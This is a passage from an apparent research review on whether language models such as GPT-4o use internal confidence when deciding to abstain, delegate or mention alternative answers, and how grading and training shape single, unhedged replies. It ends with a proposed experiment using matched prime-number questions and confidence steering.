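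$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

with both quantities in percentage points. At a confidence of 80%, this gives 46%. GPT-4o therefore abstained half the time when it was 80% confident and the instructions set a threshold of only 46%. If it had followed the instructions exactly, this would have happened only at a threshold of 80%.

| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 (%) | Indifference point in Phase 2 (%) | T<sub>50</sub> at 80% confidence in Phase 4 (%) |
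|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 77 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2 | 38 | 54 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0 | 74 | 76 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8 | 68 | 67 |

Confidence predicted abstention in all four models, but the thresholds varied widely. The researchers suggest that the models treat errors and unnecessary abstentions as unequally bad, possibly because of their training.

Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o also abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. If the probabilities of the four options add up to 100%, the most likely option has at least 25%, so a model following the instructions should never have abstained at that threshold.

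Phase 4 shows that a model can take confidence into account when told to, but it is weaker evidence that the model does so in ordinary use.

### The effect of the prompt

The prompt that worked for GPT-4o failed with Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The threshold had no significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. They conclude that the prompt's framing is critical for getting Gemma to abstain reliably.

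Choosing a prompt by its results could exaggerate the effect of the threshold, but 13 of the 20 paraphrases produced more than 80% abstention at the highest threshold, so the chosen prompt was not unusual. The selection also did not depend on Gemma's confidence in particular questions, so it is less likely to have created the link between confidence and abstention.

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 40 of 1,000 questions (4%) in Phase 2, so there was little to predict. The analysis therefore covers only models that abstain fairly often. A model that answers 96% of the time despite a warning to be careful may be following a fixed rule, and GPT-4's habit of giving one answer looks more like Llama's behavior than like GPT-4o's frequent abstentions.

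Moon tested more directly whether abstention follows a threshold or the wording of the prompt. The prompts stated a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average, so it should answer only when p exceeds t. The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

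With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. After Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. With this line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, raising t lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more as t rises.

Models also sometimes abstained on a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. This happened on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and on up to 40% for one version. It is inconsistent with a fixed estimate of p, although the stated threshold might have changed the model's estimate.

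Moon then gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold made them abstain on only about three percentage points more of the ordinary questions.

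GPT-4o, a much larger model, did respond to thresholds, and these results don't contradict that finding. But they mean that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is acting on its confidence, because one line about the permitted replies can change the rate far more than the stakes do.

### Verbal confidence as a second predictor

After Phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question and its own answer in a separate prompt and asked for a rating on a ten-level scale. GPT-4o's ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.546. Even so, they predicted its abstentions about as well as its calibrated token probabilities did. These are the results for Phase 2, with difficulty and the other controls included:

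| Predictors of GPT-4o's abstentions | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Controls only | 0.044 |
| Controls and verbal confidence | 0.148 |
| Controls and calibrated token probability | 0.153 |
| Controls and both kinds of confidence | 0.215 |

In all four models, each kind of confidence added information that the other lacked. This counts against the simpler explanation that a model chooses the digit 5 when that digit's constant logit is higher than the answer's, because that explanation involves no separate judgement of the answer. The researchers see the result as a sign of a second-order system, in which a separate evaluation also influences the decision.

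It is odd that a rating so loosely related to correctness should predict abstention so well. Kumaran examined this with eight models, including GPT-4o. Each model rated its confidence in an answer and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain, as in the Gemma 4 experiment. Kumaran measured how much better each score predicted this decision than it predicted correctness:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

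For the four models that did not reason at length, the median difference was 0.13 for verbal ratings and 0.02 for calibrated token probabilities. A difference like this could arise even if the ratings measured only the chance of being right. If a model abstains whenever its rating falls below a cut-off, the rating will predict abstention very well, even if it predicts correctness poorly.

To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. If the rest were just noise, it should predict neither abstention nor correctness. It predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Part of a verbal rating therefore seems to reflect how ready the model is to commit to its answer, whether or not the answer is right. The pattern remained when Kumaran removed the prompt's warning to be careful.

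GPT-4o's abstentions depend partly on evidence about the answer and partly on how willing the model is to give one, which has little to do with accuracy.

### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models use their confidence in a game that doesn't mention confidence or thresholds. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or hands it to an invented teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt lists 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right, so the model can judge how good the teammate is. Ackerman first asked the model all the questions in an ordinary test to find out which ones it could answer.

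All the models were from 2024 or later. OpenAI's were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and the rest included models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, with and without answer options.

A model could do well at this game just by handing over questions that look hard. If it hands over long questions and tends to get them wrong, its choices will correlate with its ability even if it has no access to its own confidence. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after controlling for other variables. These variables included the question's length, its topic, the type of answer and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, the variables also included the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

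Many of the models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. Correctness is a noisy measure of confidence, because a model can be unsure and still be right. When confidence was measured by the entropy of the model's answer probabilities in the ordinary test, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Surface cues often predicted the choice at least as well as confidence did, and they sometimes misled the models. Several models were more likely to hand over factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

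In the game, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate scored higher together than either could have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

As in Phase 2 of the abstention study, a model might delegate a question only because no answer has a high enough logit. Ackerman addressed this with a version in which the model first wrote only whether it would answer or delegate, then saw the question again before answering. Answer tokens therefore didn't compete with the delegation token. The effect was smaller but generally remained in the models tested. This makes a separate confidence signal more likely, although a model may also have learned in training which kinds of question it is bad at.

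An interim report on the same project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that GPT-4o was one of five models whose choices about when to answer tracked their knowledge on all four sets of questions, but it lost points by answering too often. OpenAI's models generally avoided handing questions over, even to a teammate who had been right every time.

GPT-4o was too cautious in the abstention study and too ready to answer in the Delegate Game. The abstention prompt advised it to be "safe", while the game only gave it the option of delegating to a teammate. Under the two-stage model, GPT-4o could be using the same sort of confidence signal in both cases, with the wording moving its threshold for answering a long way in either direction.

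### Why abstention doesn't explain missing alternatives

The abstention studies used questions with one right answer, where low confidence is a reason to decline to answer. A model continuing the sequence 7, 11, 15 can be certain that 19 and 15 are both right. If it answers 19, even a perfect estimate of its chance of being right would not lead it to mention 15.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that existing methods for deciding when to abstain do not separate ambiguity in the question from gaps in the model's knowledge. A model may represent the two differently. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats ambiguity, limited knowledge and safety as separate grounds for abstaining, and describes earlier work in which probes detected ambiguity from very few neurons. An ambiguity signal would be more useful for deciding whether to mention 15 than an estimate of whether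 19 is correct.

Abstaining also differs in form from adding an alternative answer. In Phase 2, GPT-4o chose one of five digits, and the prompt defined the fifth. A model that adds "or 15" has to continue a reply that is already complete, usually without being asked to. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) traces the choice between answering and abstaining to a small subset of a model's components. The same components may or may not affect what a model writes after its first answer.

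Another of Ackerman's experiments, the Second Chance Game, comes closer to testing alternatives. Ackerman showed the model a multiple-choice question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer was wrong, and asked it to choose a different one. The model couldn't see its previous answer, so to follow the instruction it had to work out what it would have said. For comparison, Ackerman also told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again.

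GPT-4o changed its answer more often when told it had been wrong. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that when GPT-4o changed its answer, it switched to the option it had previously ranked second most probable in 43.5% of cases on science questions and 73.1% on factual ones. Choosing at random among the other three options would give 33%. GPT-4o can therefore choose its second most probable answer without first writing down the most probable one. But the prompt contained the options and an instruction to change the answer, and even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

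A model could also use its confidence to decide whether to abstain, but follow a fixed rule about how many answers to give. Suppose human judges rewarded "I don't know" on questions the model could not answer and a single definite answer on all others. The model might learn to abstain when its confidence was low and to give exactly one answer otherwise. Its abstentions would then closely follow its confidence, but it would still omit 15 out of habit.

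## How training produces single, unhedged answers

A model that abstains when its confidence is low may still give only one answer whenever it does answer. The fixed-rule account attributes this to training, and the case for it is strong because several ordinary parts of training favour a single definite answer regardless of the model's confidence.

### Grading that rewards one answer at every level of confidence

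Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to guess. Suppose a model has to give the next number in the sequence 7, 11, 15, and the answer key contains only one number. If that number is 19 with probability p, replying "19" earns p points on average. "I don't know" earns 0, as does "19 or 15" if the grader accepts only a single answer.

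| Chance that the key says 19 | Score for "19" | Score for "19 or 15" | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The expected score falls as confidence falls, but a single answer scores higher than the other two replies in every row. A model trained on these scores needs its probabilities to choose between 19 and 15, but not to decide how many answers to give. Kalai and colleagues prove the part about abstention, that "I don't know" is never the best reply under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

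A better answer key would include both 19 and 15, but the reply "19" would still earn the full point. Adding 15 could not raise the score, so even a slight preference for short replies would be enough to remove the 15.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". They also asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

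This argument applies to GPT-4 only indirectly. Benchmarks measure finished models, and developers need not use the scores in training. The argument applies most directly to models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the reward itself is often 1 or 0. GPT-4 learned from people's judgements of replies, and people can reward a useful hedge.

Different grading would make confidence matter. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With no points for "I don't know", the expected score for answering is

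$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). The model gains 0.2 points on average by answering at p = 0.8 and loses 0.2 by answering at p = 0.7, so it needs an estimate of p to do well.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

People who rate replies tend to favour typical text, which can narrow the range of answers a model gives. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset of replies rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each reply was by the average log probability that a pretrained model gave its tokens. The more typical reply in a pair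 tended to have the higher helpfulness rating.

Leaving out noise, they describe the reward for a reply y as

$$\text{reward}(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$$

Here u is how useful the reply really is, p<sub>0</sub> is the probability the pretrained model gives it, and α is the weight raters give to typicality. If raters had no bias toward typical replies, α would be zero. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5.

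Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises the reward but penalises the model for moving far from its pretrained version. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy among equally useful replies is

$$p_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Whenever α is positive, γ is above 1 and the most probable answer gains at the expense of the others. This table applies the formula to the prime numbers under 10, with α = 0.57 and made-up values for the pretrained probabilities and β:

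| Answer | Pretrained probability | After training, β = 0.57 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

All four answers are right, so the 0.95 would reflect how typical 7 is as an answer, not how likely it is to be correct.

Two answers that start with equal probability stay equal under this narrowing, so it isn't strictly a fixed rule. It also affects which answer the model gives, not how many it gives. It could still explain single answers if the reply "7" is more typical than "7, but 2, 3 and 5 are also prime", because training would widen the gap between those two replies. That is plausible, but the estimate of α comes from replies in general, not from comparisons of single answers with lists.

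Some developers use models instead of people as judges, and these judges can be more directly biased against hedging. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists "assertiveness", a tendency to favour confident answers over hedged ones, among these judges' biases.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, probably causes more of the narrowing than training on preferences does. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by versions of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, at successive stages of training. Diversity was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after training on preferences, so about 70% of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning. If the example replies nearly always give one answer, a model can learn to do the same without any reward for it.

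The effect of imitation depends on the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity toward that of the training data, and that some models start out too diverse.

Models can still produce much of the lost variety when asked for it. When Zhang and colleagues asked Tulu for several poems with a probability for each, diversity stayed at around 30% throughout post-training. They also tested about ten other models, including GPT-4.1, on 40 questions such as "Name a US state". Asking for probabilities led the models to give a larger share of the possible correct answers, and almost all the answers they listed were still correct.

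Asking for probabilities may not be necessary to get alternative answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) let GPT-4o give up to 100 answers to simple questions. It covered 93% of the valid answers when asked to list them and 87% when asked for probabilities as well. GPT-4o could produce most of the alternatives, and whether it did depended on the wording of the request. The fixed-rule account would predict this, although a request for a list also gives the model more steps in which to find answers.

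### Rewards for accurate confidence

Training can also make a reply depend on confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a question, give an answer and state its confidence q as a number from 0 to 1. The reward was

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

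$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. If p is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.45 for 0.5 and 0.40 for 1. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some penalties for inaccurate confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which would score 0.

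The training questions required facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information. They compared their reward with the usual one for right answers only:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
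| Reward for right answers only | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward made the stated confidence much more accurate, with almost no loss of right answers. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Telling the model trained only on right answers to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

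The improvement carried over to other subjects, but an error of 0.21 is still large. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers in separate runs.

This training made the model's stated confidence depend on how likely its answer was to be right, but each reply still contained one answer, whether the stated confidence was 0.95 or 0.30. Confidence can therefore determine one part of a model's reply while another part follows a fixed rule.

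### Rewards for several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended this method to replies with several answers. They trained Qwen3-8B to give K different answers after a single stretch of reasoning, and rewarded it for each one that was right:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i$$

In a second version, the model also stated a confidence q<sub>i</sub> for each answer, and the researchers subtracted the average of the squared errors (q<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>)² from the score. Suppose a model lists 19, 15 and 23 as continuations of 7, 11, 15, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The first two are right, so it scores 2 − (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04)/3 = 1.93. A model that gave only 19 could score at most 1.

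The researchers chose three kinds of task: medical diagnosis, questions about a text with missing paragraphs, and programming problems. In diagnosis, several conditions can fit a patient's symptoms. The questions have one right answer, but the remaining text is often not enough to determine it. The programming problems have many correct solutions. For comparison, the researchers trained a model to give one answer, then either sampled it three times or asked it for three answers at once. The table shows the average number of right answers in a set of three, for the version without confidence scores.

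| Task | Trained for one, sampled three times | Trained for one, asked for three | Trained for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Questions with missing paragraphs | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

Training for several answers helped in all three tasks. In 30 attempts at a diagnosis, the model trained to give three answers named about eight different conditions on average, twice as many as the model trained to give one. It also used fewer tokens, because separate samples tend to repeat the same reasoning. But its first diagnosis was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model.

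The change in behaviour under a different reward is good evidence that language models don't have to give single answers. But the researchers fixed the number of answers at three in these experiments, so the model learned to list three diagnoses whether or not it is sure of the first. The results therefore aren't evidence that the model uses its confidence to decide how many answers to give.

Confidence affects only the numbers beside the answers, and those numbers are not always accurate. On the questions with missing paragraphs, the stated confidences for the three answers tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time.

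### Learning to say "I don't know"

A model trained to say "I don't know" might learn to detect whether it can answer a question correctly, or it might learn which kinds of question call for that response. The two policies can produce the same responses to the training questions but different responses to new ones.

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about dated events, some of which have no answer. One unanswerable question was who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested for comparison, named Pierre Fabre. During reinforcement learning, a model earned 1 point for replying "No Answer" to an unanswerable question and up to 2 points for a good answer to any other question.

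The researchers then tested the models on SQuAD, a set of reading questions on other subjects, 1,531 of which have no answer in the text. The results for Qwen2.5 1.5B were:

| Stage of training | Correctly replied "No Answer" | Wrongly replied "No Answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on dated events | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1,052 | 665 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |

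After reinforcement learning, the model answered nearly every question, although its training had rewarded abstention. Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the model replied "No Answer" every time.

A simple calculation makes both results less surprising. Suppose a model can't tell which questions are unanswerable and earns 1 point on average for answering the others. With 12.4% unanswerable, always answering earns 0.876 points per question and always abstaining earns 0.124. At 50%, both earn 0.5, so if answers score even slightly lower, always abstaining is better. In both cases the model can settle on a fixed rule that ignores the individual question.

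Other training methods have produced abstention that transfers better. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also used reinforcement learning and reports that a model with 3 billion parameters abstained more appropriately in areas outside its training. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) built training examples from the gaps in a model's knowledge and found that its ability to refuse carried over to other tasks. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) asks a model each question several times and uses the share of right answers as a score in training, so the training reflects degrees of knowledge.

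Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested more carefully whether a model was checking its own knowledge. They asked each trivia question in one conversation and asked whether the model knew the answer in another. The model earned 2 points for a right answer and "yes", 0 for a wrong answer and "yes", and 1 for "no" whether its answer was right or wrong. It could not raise its score by answering wrongly on purpose, because a right answer never earned less than a wrong one with the same "yes" or "no".

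They measured self-knowledge by comparing how often the model said "yes" when its answer was right (the hit rate) and when it was wrong (the false alarm rate):

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A model that always says "yes" scores 0, and rates of 69% and 31% give a score of about 1. Training raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 0.29 to 1.02.

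The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On 78% of the questions, up from 60%, Qwen2.5 3B either answered correctly or abstained when its answer would have been wrong. Its accuracy on the ordinary questions also rose during training, so better self-knowledge may not explain the whole gain.

Invented facts provide a stronger test because a model can't use general knowledge to judge which of them it knows. Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained its self-knowledge using only real trivia. Its self-knowledge score on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy in answering them stayed at about 51%.

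This is good evidence that the model had learned to use some internal sign of what it knew, and not just the type of question. But the sign may be familiarity, since the model had seen half of the questions during training and might recognise them without assessing its answers.

### Trained policies that use confidence

These studies show that a model's behavior can be both trained and guided by confidence. Training can teach a model to respond differently depending on how confident it is, much as a driving instructor can teach a learner to slow down when the road is hard to see.

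A fixed rule differs from such a policy in how the model responds to a change in its confidence. If x is the question and C the internal confidence, a fixed rule means that

$$P(\text{mentions alternatives} \mid x, C = c)$$

is the same for every value of c. If the probability changes when only C changes, confidence guides the behaviour, even if the model learned to respond that way from human raters.

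A small change in grading could determine whether a model gives one answer or includes alternatives. Suppose a grader gives 1 point if the wanted answer appears anywhere in the reply and deducts k points for each extra answer. If the model assigns probability 0.6 to 19 being the wanted number and 0.4 to 15, then "19" has an expected score of 0.6 and "19 or 15" has a score of 1 − k. Adding 15 raises the expected score only if k is below 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, k must be below 0.1.

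With k = 0.2, the best policy is therefore to mention 15 in the first case and omit it in the second. With k = 0.6, it is to give one answer in both cases, because a second answer can never have a probability above 0.5. With k = 0, listing more answers never lowers the score. Training produces all of these policies, but only the k = 0.2 policy uses confidence to decide whether to mention 15.

An internal signal can also override a learned default. Claude, for example, declines questions about people by default, but a signal that the person is familiar can lead it to answer. So evidence that GPT-4 learned to give single answers in post-training would not rule out confidence as an explanation for why it leaves out alternatives.

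It is unclear which of these policies GPT-4's training favoured, because OpenAI has not released the raters' comparisons for GPT-4 or the reward model trained on them. Outside researchers can't check whether a reply such as "19, though 15 is possible" received a higher or lower reward than "19", or whether the difference depended on how likely 15 was to be right. They also don't know how often the example replies used to train GPT-4 listed several answers, or how much benchmark scores influenced OpenAI's choice between versions of the model.

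## A test that would separate confidence from a fixed rule

The defining feature of a fixed rule is that the model mentions alternatives equally often whatever its confidence. Outside researchers can't see which replies GPT-4's training rewarded, but they can test for this feature in any model they can still run. This section proposes an experiment that combines published methods and that no one has reported running. Researchers would measure a model's confidence in an answer, then ask the same question in an ordinary way and record whether the reply mentions other answers. In later steps, they would change the model's confidence while keeping the question the same.

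### Matched questions

The questions cross two factors: whether one answer or several are right, and whether the model's confidence in its answer is high or low. Prime numbers make a simple example, with the right answers in brackets:

| | Confidence probably high | Confidence probably low |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Which prime number lies between 8 and 12? (11) | Which prime number lies between 8,000 and 8,010? (8,009) |
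| Several right answers | Which prime number lies between 8 and 14? (11, 13) | Which prime number lies between 8,000 and 8,012? (8,009, 8,011) |

The two questions in each column differ by a single number, so subject and wording are unlikely to explain a difference in the replies. The sorting of questions into columns is only a guess until researchers measure the model's confidence. The phrase "Which prime number" implies that there is only one answer, which could make the model mention alternatives less often for all four questions, so researchers should repeat the test with other wordings.

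A full test needs hundreds of questions on many subjects. The best starting point is the public dataset from *Why Don't You Know?*, which has 539 matched sets, each containing a single-answer and a multi-answer question on the same subject. To make each single-answer question, the researchers chose one right answer, had GPT-5 rewrite the question so that only this answer fitted, and had people check the result. The multi-answer questions need new wording, because "Name one of" limits the reply to one answer. Returning to the original questions, from *MAQA* (2024), wouldn't solve this, because most imply that the reply should list every answer.

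The labels in other datasets need checking. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that some questions in AmbigQA, a widely used set of ambiguous questions, have only one answer. For example, "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" was labeled ambiguous because someone had split one request into two. The paper provides 100 verified questions, 96 of them from AmbigQA. Single-answer labels can also be wrong. *A²Search* (2025) identified alternative answers for 19.0% of 49,938 questions from three standard datasets.

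The main test should exclude questions that are too vague to answer. *Why Don't You Know?* found that uncertainty scores fall when a question is vague, so a model can look confident just because it has settled on one reading.

### Measuring confidence before the test

Researchers should measure confidence before they introduce any instruction about alternatives. In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's confidence scores from a prompt that stated a threshold already reflected that threshold, so only the scores from the earlier phase could serve as an independent measure.

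Four measures are available, and none of the prompts should invite a list:

- **Probability:** add up the probabilities of the different wordings of each answer.
- **Sampling:** draw 50 replies and group them by meaning. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) samples with an ordinary task prompt that doesn't mention ambiguity, so any alternatives appear without an invitation.
- **Self-report:** show the model the question and its answer in a new conversation, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. In another conversation, ask how likely it is that a different answer is also right.
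- **Probe:** read the activations at the last token of the answer, using a probe trained on other subjects and checked against the usual controls.

The samples also determine which alternatives count. Researchers might require an alternative to appear at least twice in the 50 samples, which an answer with a probability of 0.1 would do 97% of the time. There should be enough suitable questions, since Kirchhof and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B's samples contained several answers to 46% of general-knowledge questions.

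Post-training may have made some alternative answers too improbable to appear in samples. Researchers can show the model these answers and ask whether each is right, but they should analyse them separately from the sampled ones, because a model can recognise an answer that it had not computed.

Sampling and probability are poor measures of confidence when several answers are right, because the model spreads its probability over them. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no score calculated from the output distribution alone can reliably distinguish this spread from one caused by a lack of knowledge.

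Researchers should sort questions into high and low confidence by self-report or probe, either of which can assess one answer at a time. Tomov and colleagues provide versions of MAQA and AmbigQA with estimated answer frequencies. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they estimate frequencies of 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that gives the two names in roughly these proportions may still be fully confident in both.

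### Asking the question freely

In the main phase, researchers ask the model each question in a new conversation, without limiting the length of the reply or mentioning alternatives. They draw 20 replies to each question and record the share that name at least one real alternative. They should separately count replies that hedge without naming another answer, ask what the user meant, or name another answer only to reject it, with one count for each kind.

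*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports a test close to this phase, run on ten models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. A judge model recorded whether each reply gave an answer, asked a clarifying question or refused. Typically more than 95% of replies contained an answer, and clarifying questions were rare. But this scoring does not measure whether a model left out alternative answers, because "11" and "11 or 13" both count as answers.

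Su and Cardie also asked the models directly whether each question was ambiguous. Most models identified more than half of the ambiguous questions, often 60 to 80%, but GPT-4 identified only 15 to 27%. It classified about 90% of the unambiguous ones correctly, so it seems to have been strongly biased towards calling questions unambiguous. Some of its apparent errors may be due to incorrect labels in AmbigQA. Even so, GPT-4 may often have given one answer because it didn't identify the question as ambiguous.

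### Predictions of the four accounts

The confidence account needs two rows in the table of predictions, because a model can have high confidence that 11 is right without having high confidence that it is the only right answer. The predictions are for a test in which researchers count only alternatives that appeared in the model's samples.

| Account | Lower confidence in the answer | Several right answers instead of one | Steering confidence down | Higher stated cost of omission |
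|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not computed | No consistent effect | More mentions if the model finds another answer in that run | No effect | Little effect without extra reasoning |
| Fixed rule | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect, or the same shift at every confidence level |
| Most probable answer | No effect beyond that of the output distribution | More mentions only if lists are common in similar text | No effect unless the output distribution changes | Depends on the wording of the instruction |
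| Confidence that the answer is right | More mentions | No effect at equal confidence | More mentions | More mentions, starting with the most doubtful answers |
| Confidence that the answer is the only one | More mentions if the model also doubts that it is the only one | More mentions | More mentions if steering targets this state | More mentions, starting with the likeliest alternatives |

The account that the model didn't compute the alternative is the hardest to test through behaviour. If an alternative appears in one sample, the model can produce it, but it may not have computed it in the run where it gave a different answer. On open-weight models, a probe at the end of the first answer could help if the probe was trained on alternatives the model hadn't read.

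### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose model A follows a fixed rule and mentions an alternative in 10% of its replies. Model B follows a confidence-guided policy in which the log-odds of mentioning an alternative are 3 − 5C, where C is its confidence that its answer is right:

$$P(\text{mention}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3 - 5C)}}$$

| Confidence C | Log-odds for model B | Model B mentions an alternative | Model A mentions an alternative |
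|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 82% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.9 | −1.5 | 18% | 10% |

A few dozen questions at each level would be enough to tell these models apart. But on easy questions, where C lies between 0.95 and 1, model B's rate varies only from 15% to 12%. Researchers would need about 2,200 questions at each end of that range to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A model that almost always gives one answer to easy questions may therefore be following either policy.

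Even the difference between 82% and 18% would not prove that confidence guides model B. Texts about obscure subjects may list rival answers more often, and the model may have learned to imitate them. Its mentions of rival answers would then rise as its confidence fell, but the obscurity of the subject would cause both.

### Steering confidence with the question held fixed

An intervention leaves the text unchanged, so it can rule out the effect of subject matter. Researchers could build the confidence vector in a model such as Gemma 3 27B, using the method from Kumaran and colleagues' study of verbal confidence.

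They can also hold the first answer fixed by supplying "11", adding the vector at its last token, and letting the model either stop or continue with "and 13". Kumaran and colleagues found that steering at the last token of an answer changed Gemma's confidence rating.

If steering lowered model B's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, the rate at which it mentions alternative answers would rise from 18% to 50%, while model A's rate would stay at 10%. Researchers would have to check that the steering had worked before drawing conclusions from a null result, for example by asking for a confidence rating after the same intervention.

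Such a vector might simply promote words such as "or". In that case the model would also add alternatives where none exist, as in "11 or 12". Researchers should therefore steer on single-answer questions too, and count how many of the added answers also appear in the model's samples. Random vectors of equal length and steering at unrelated tokens would be further controls.

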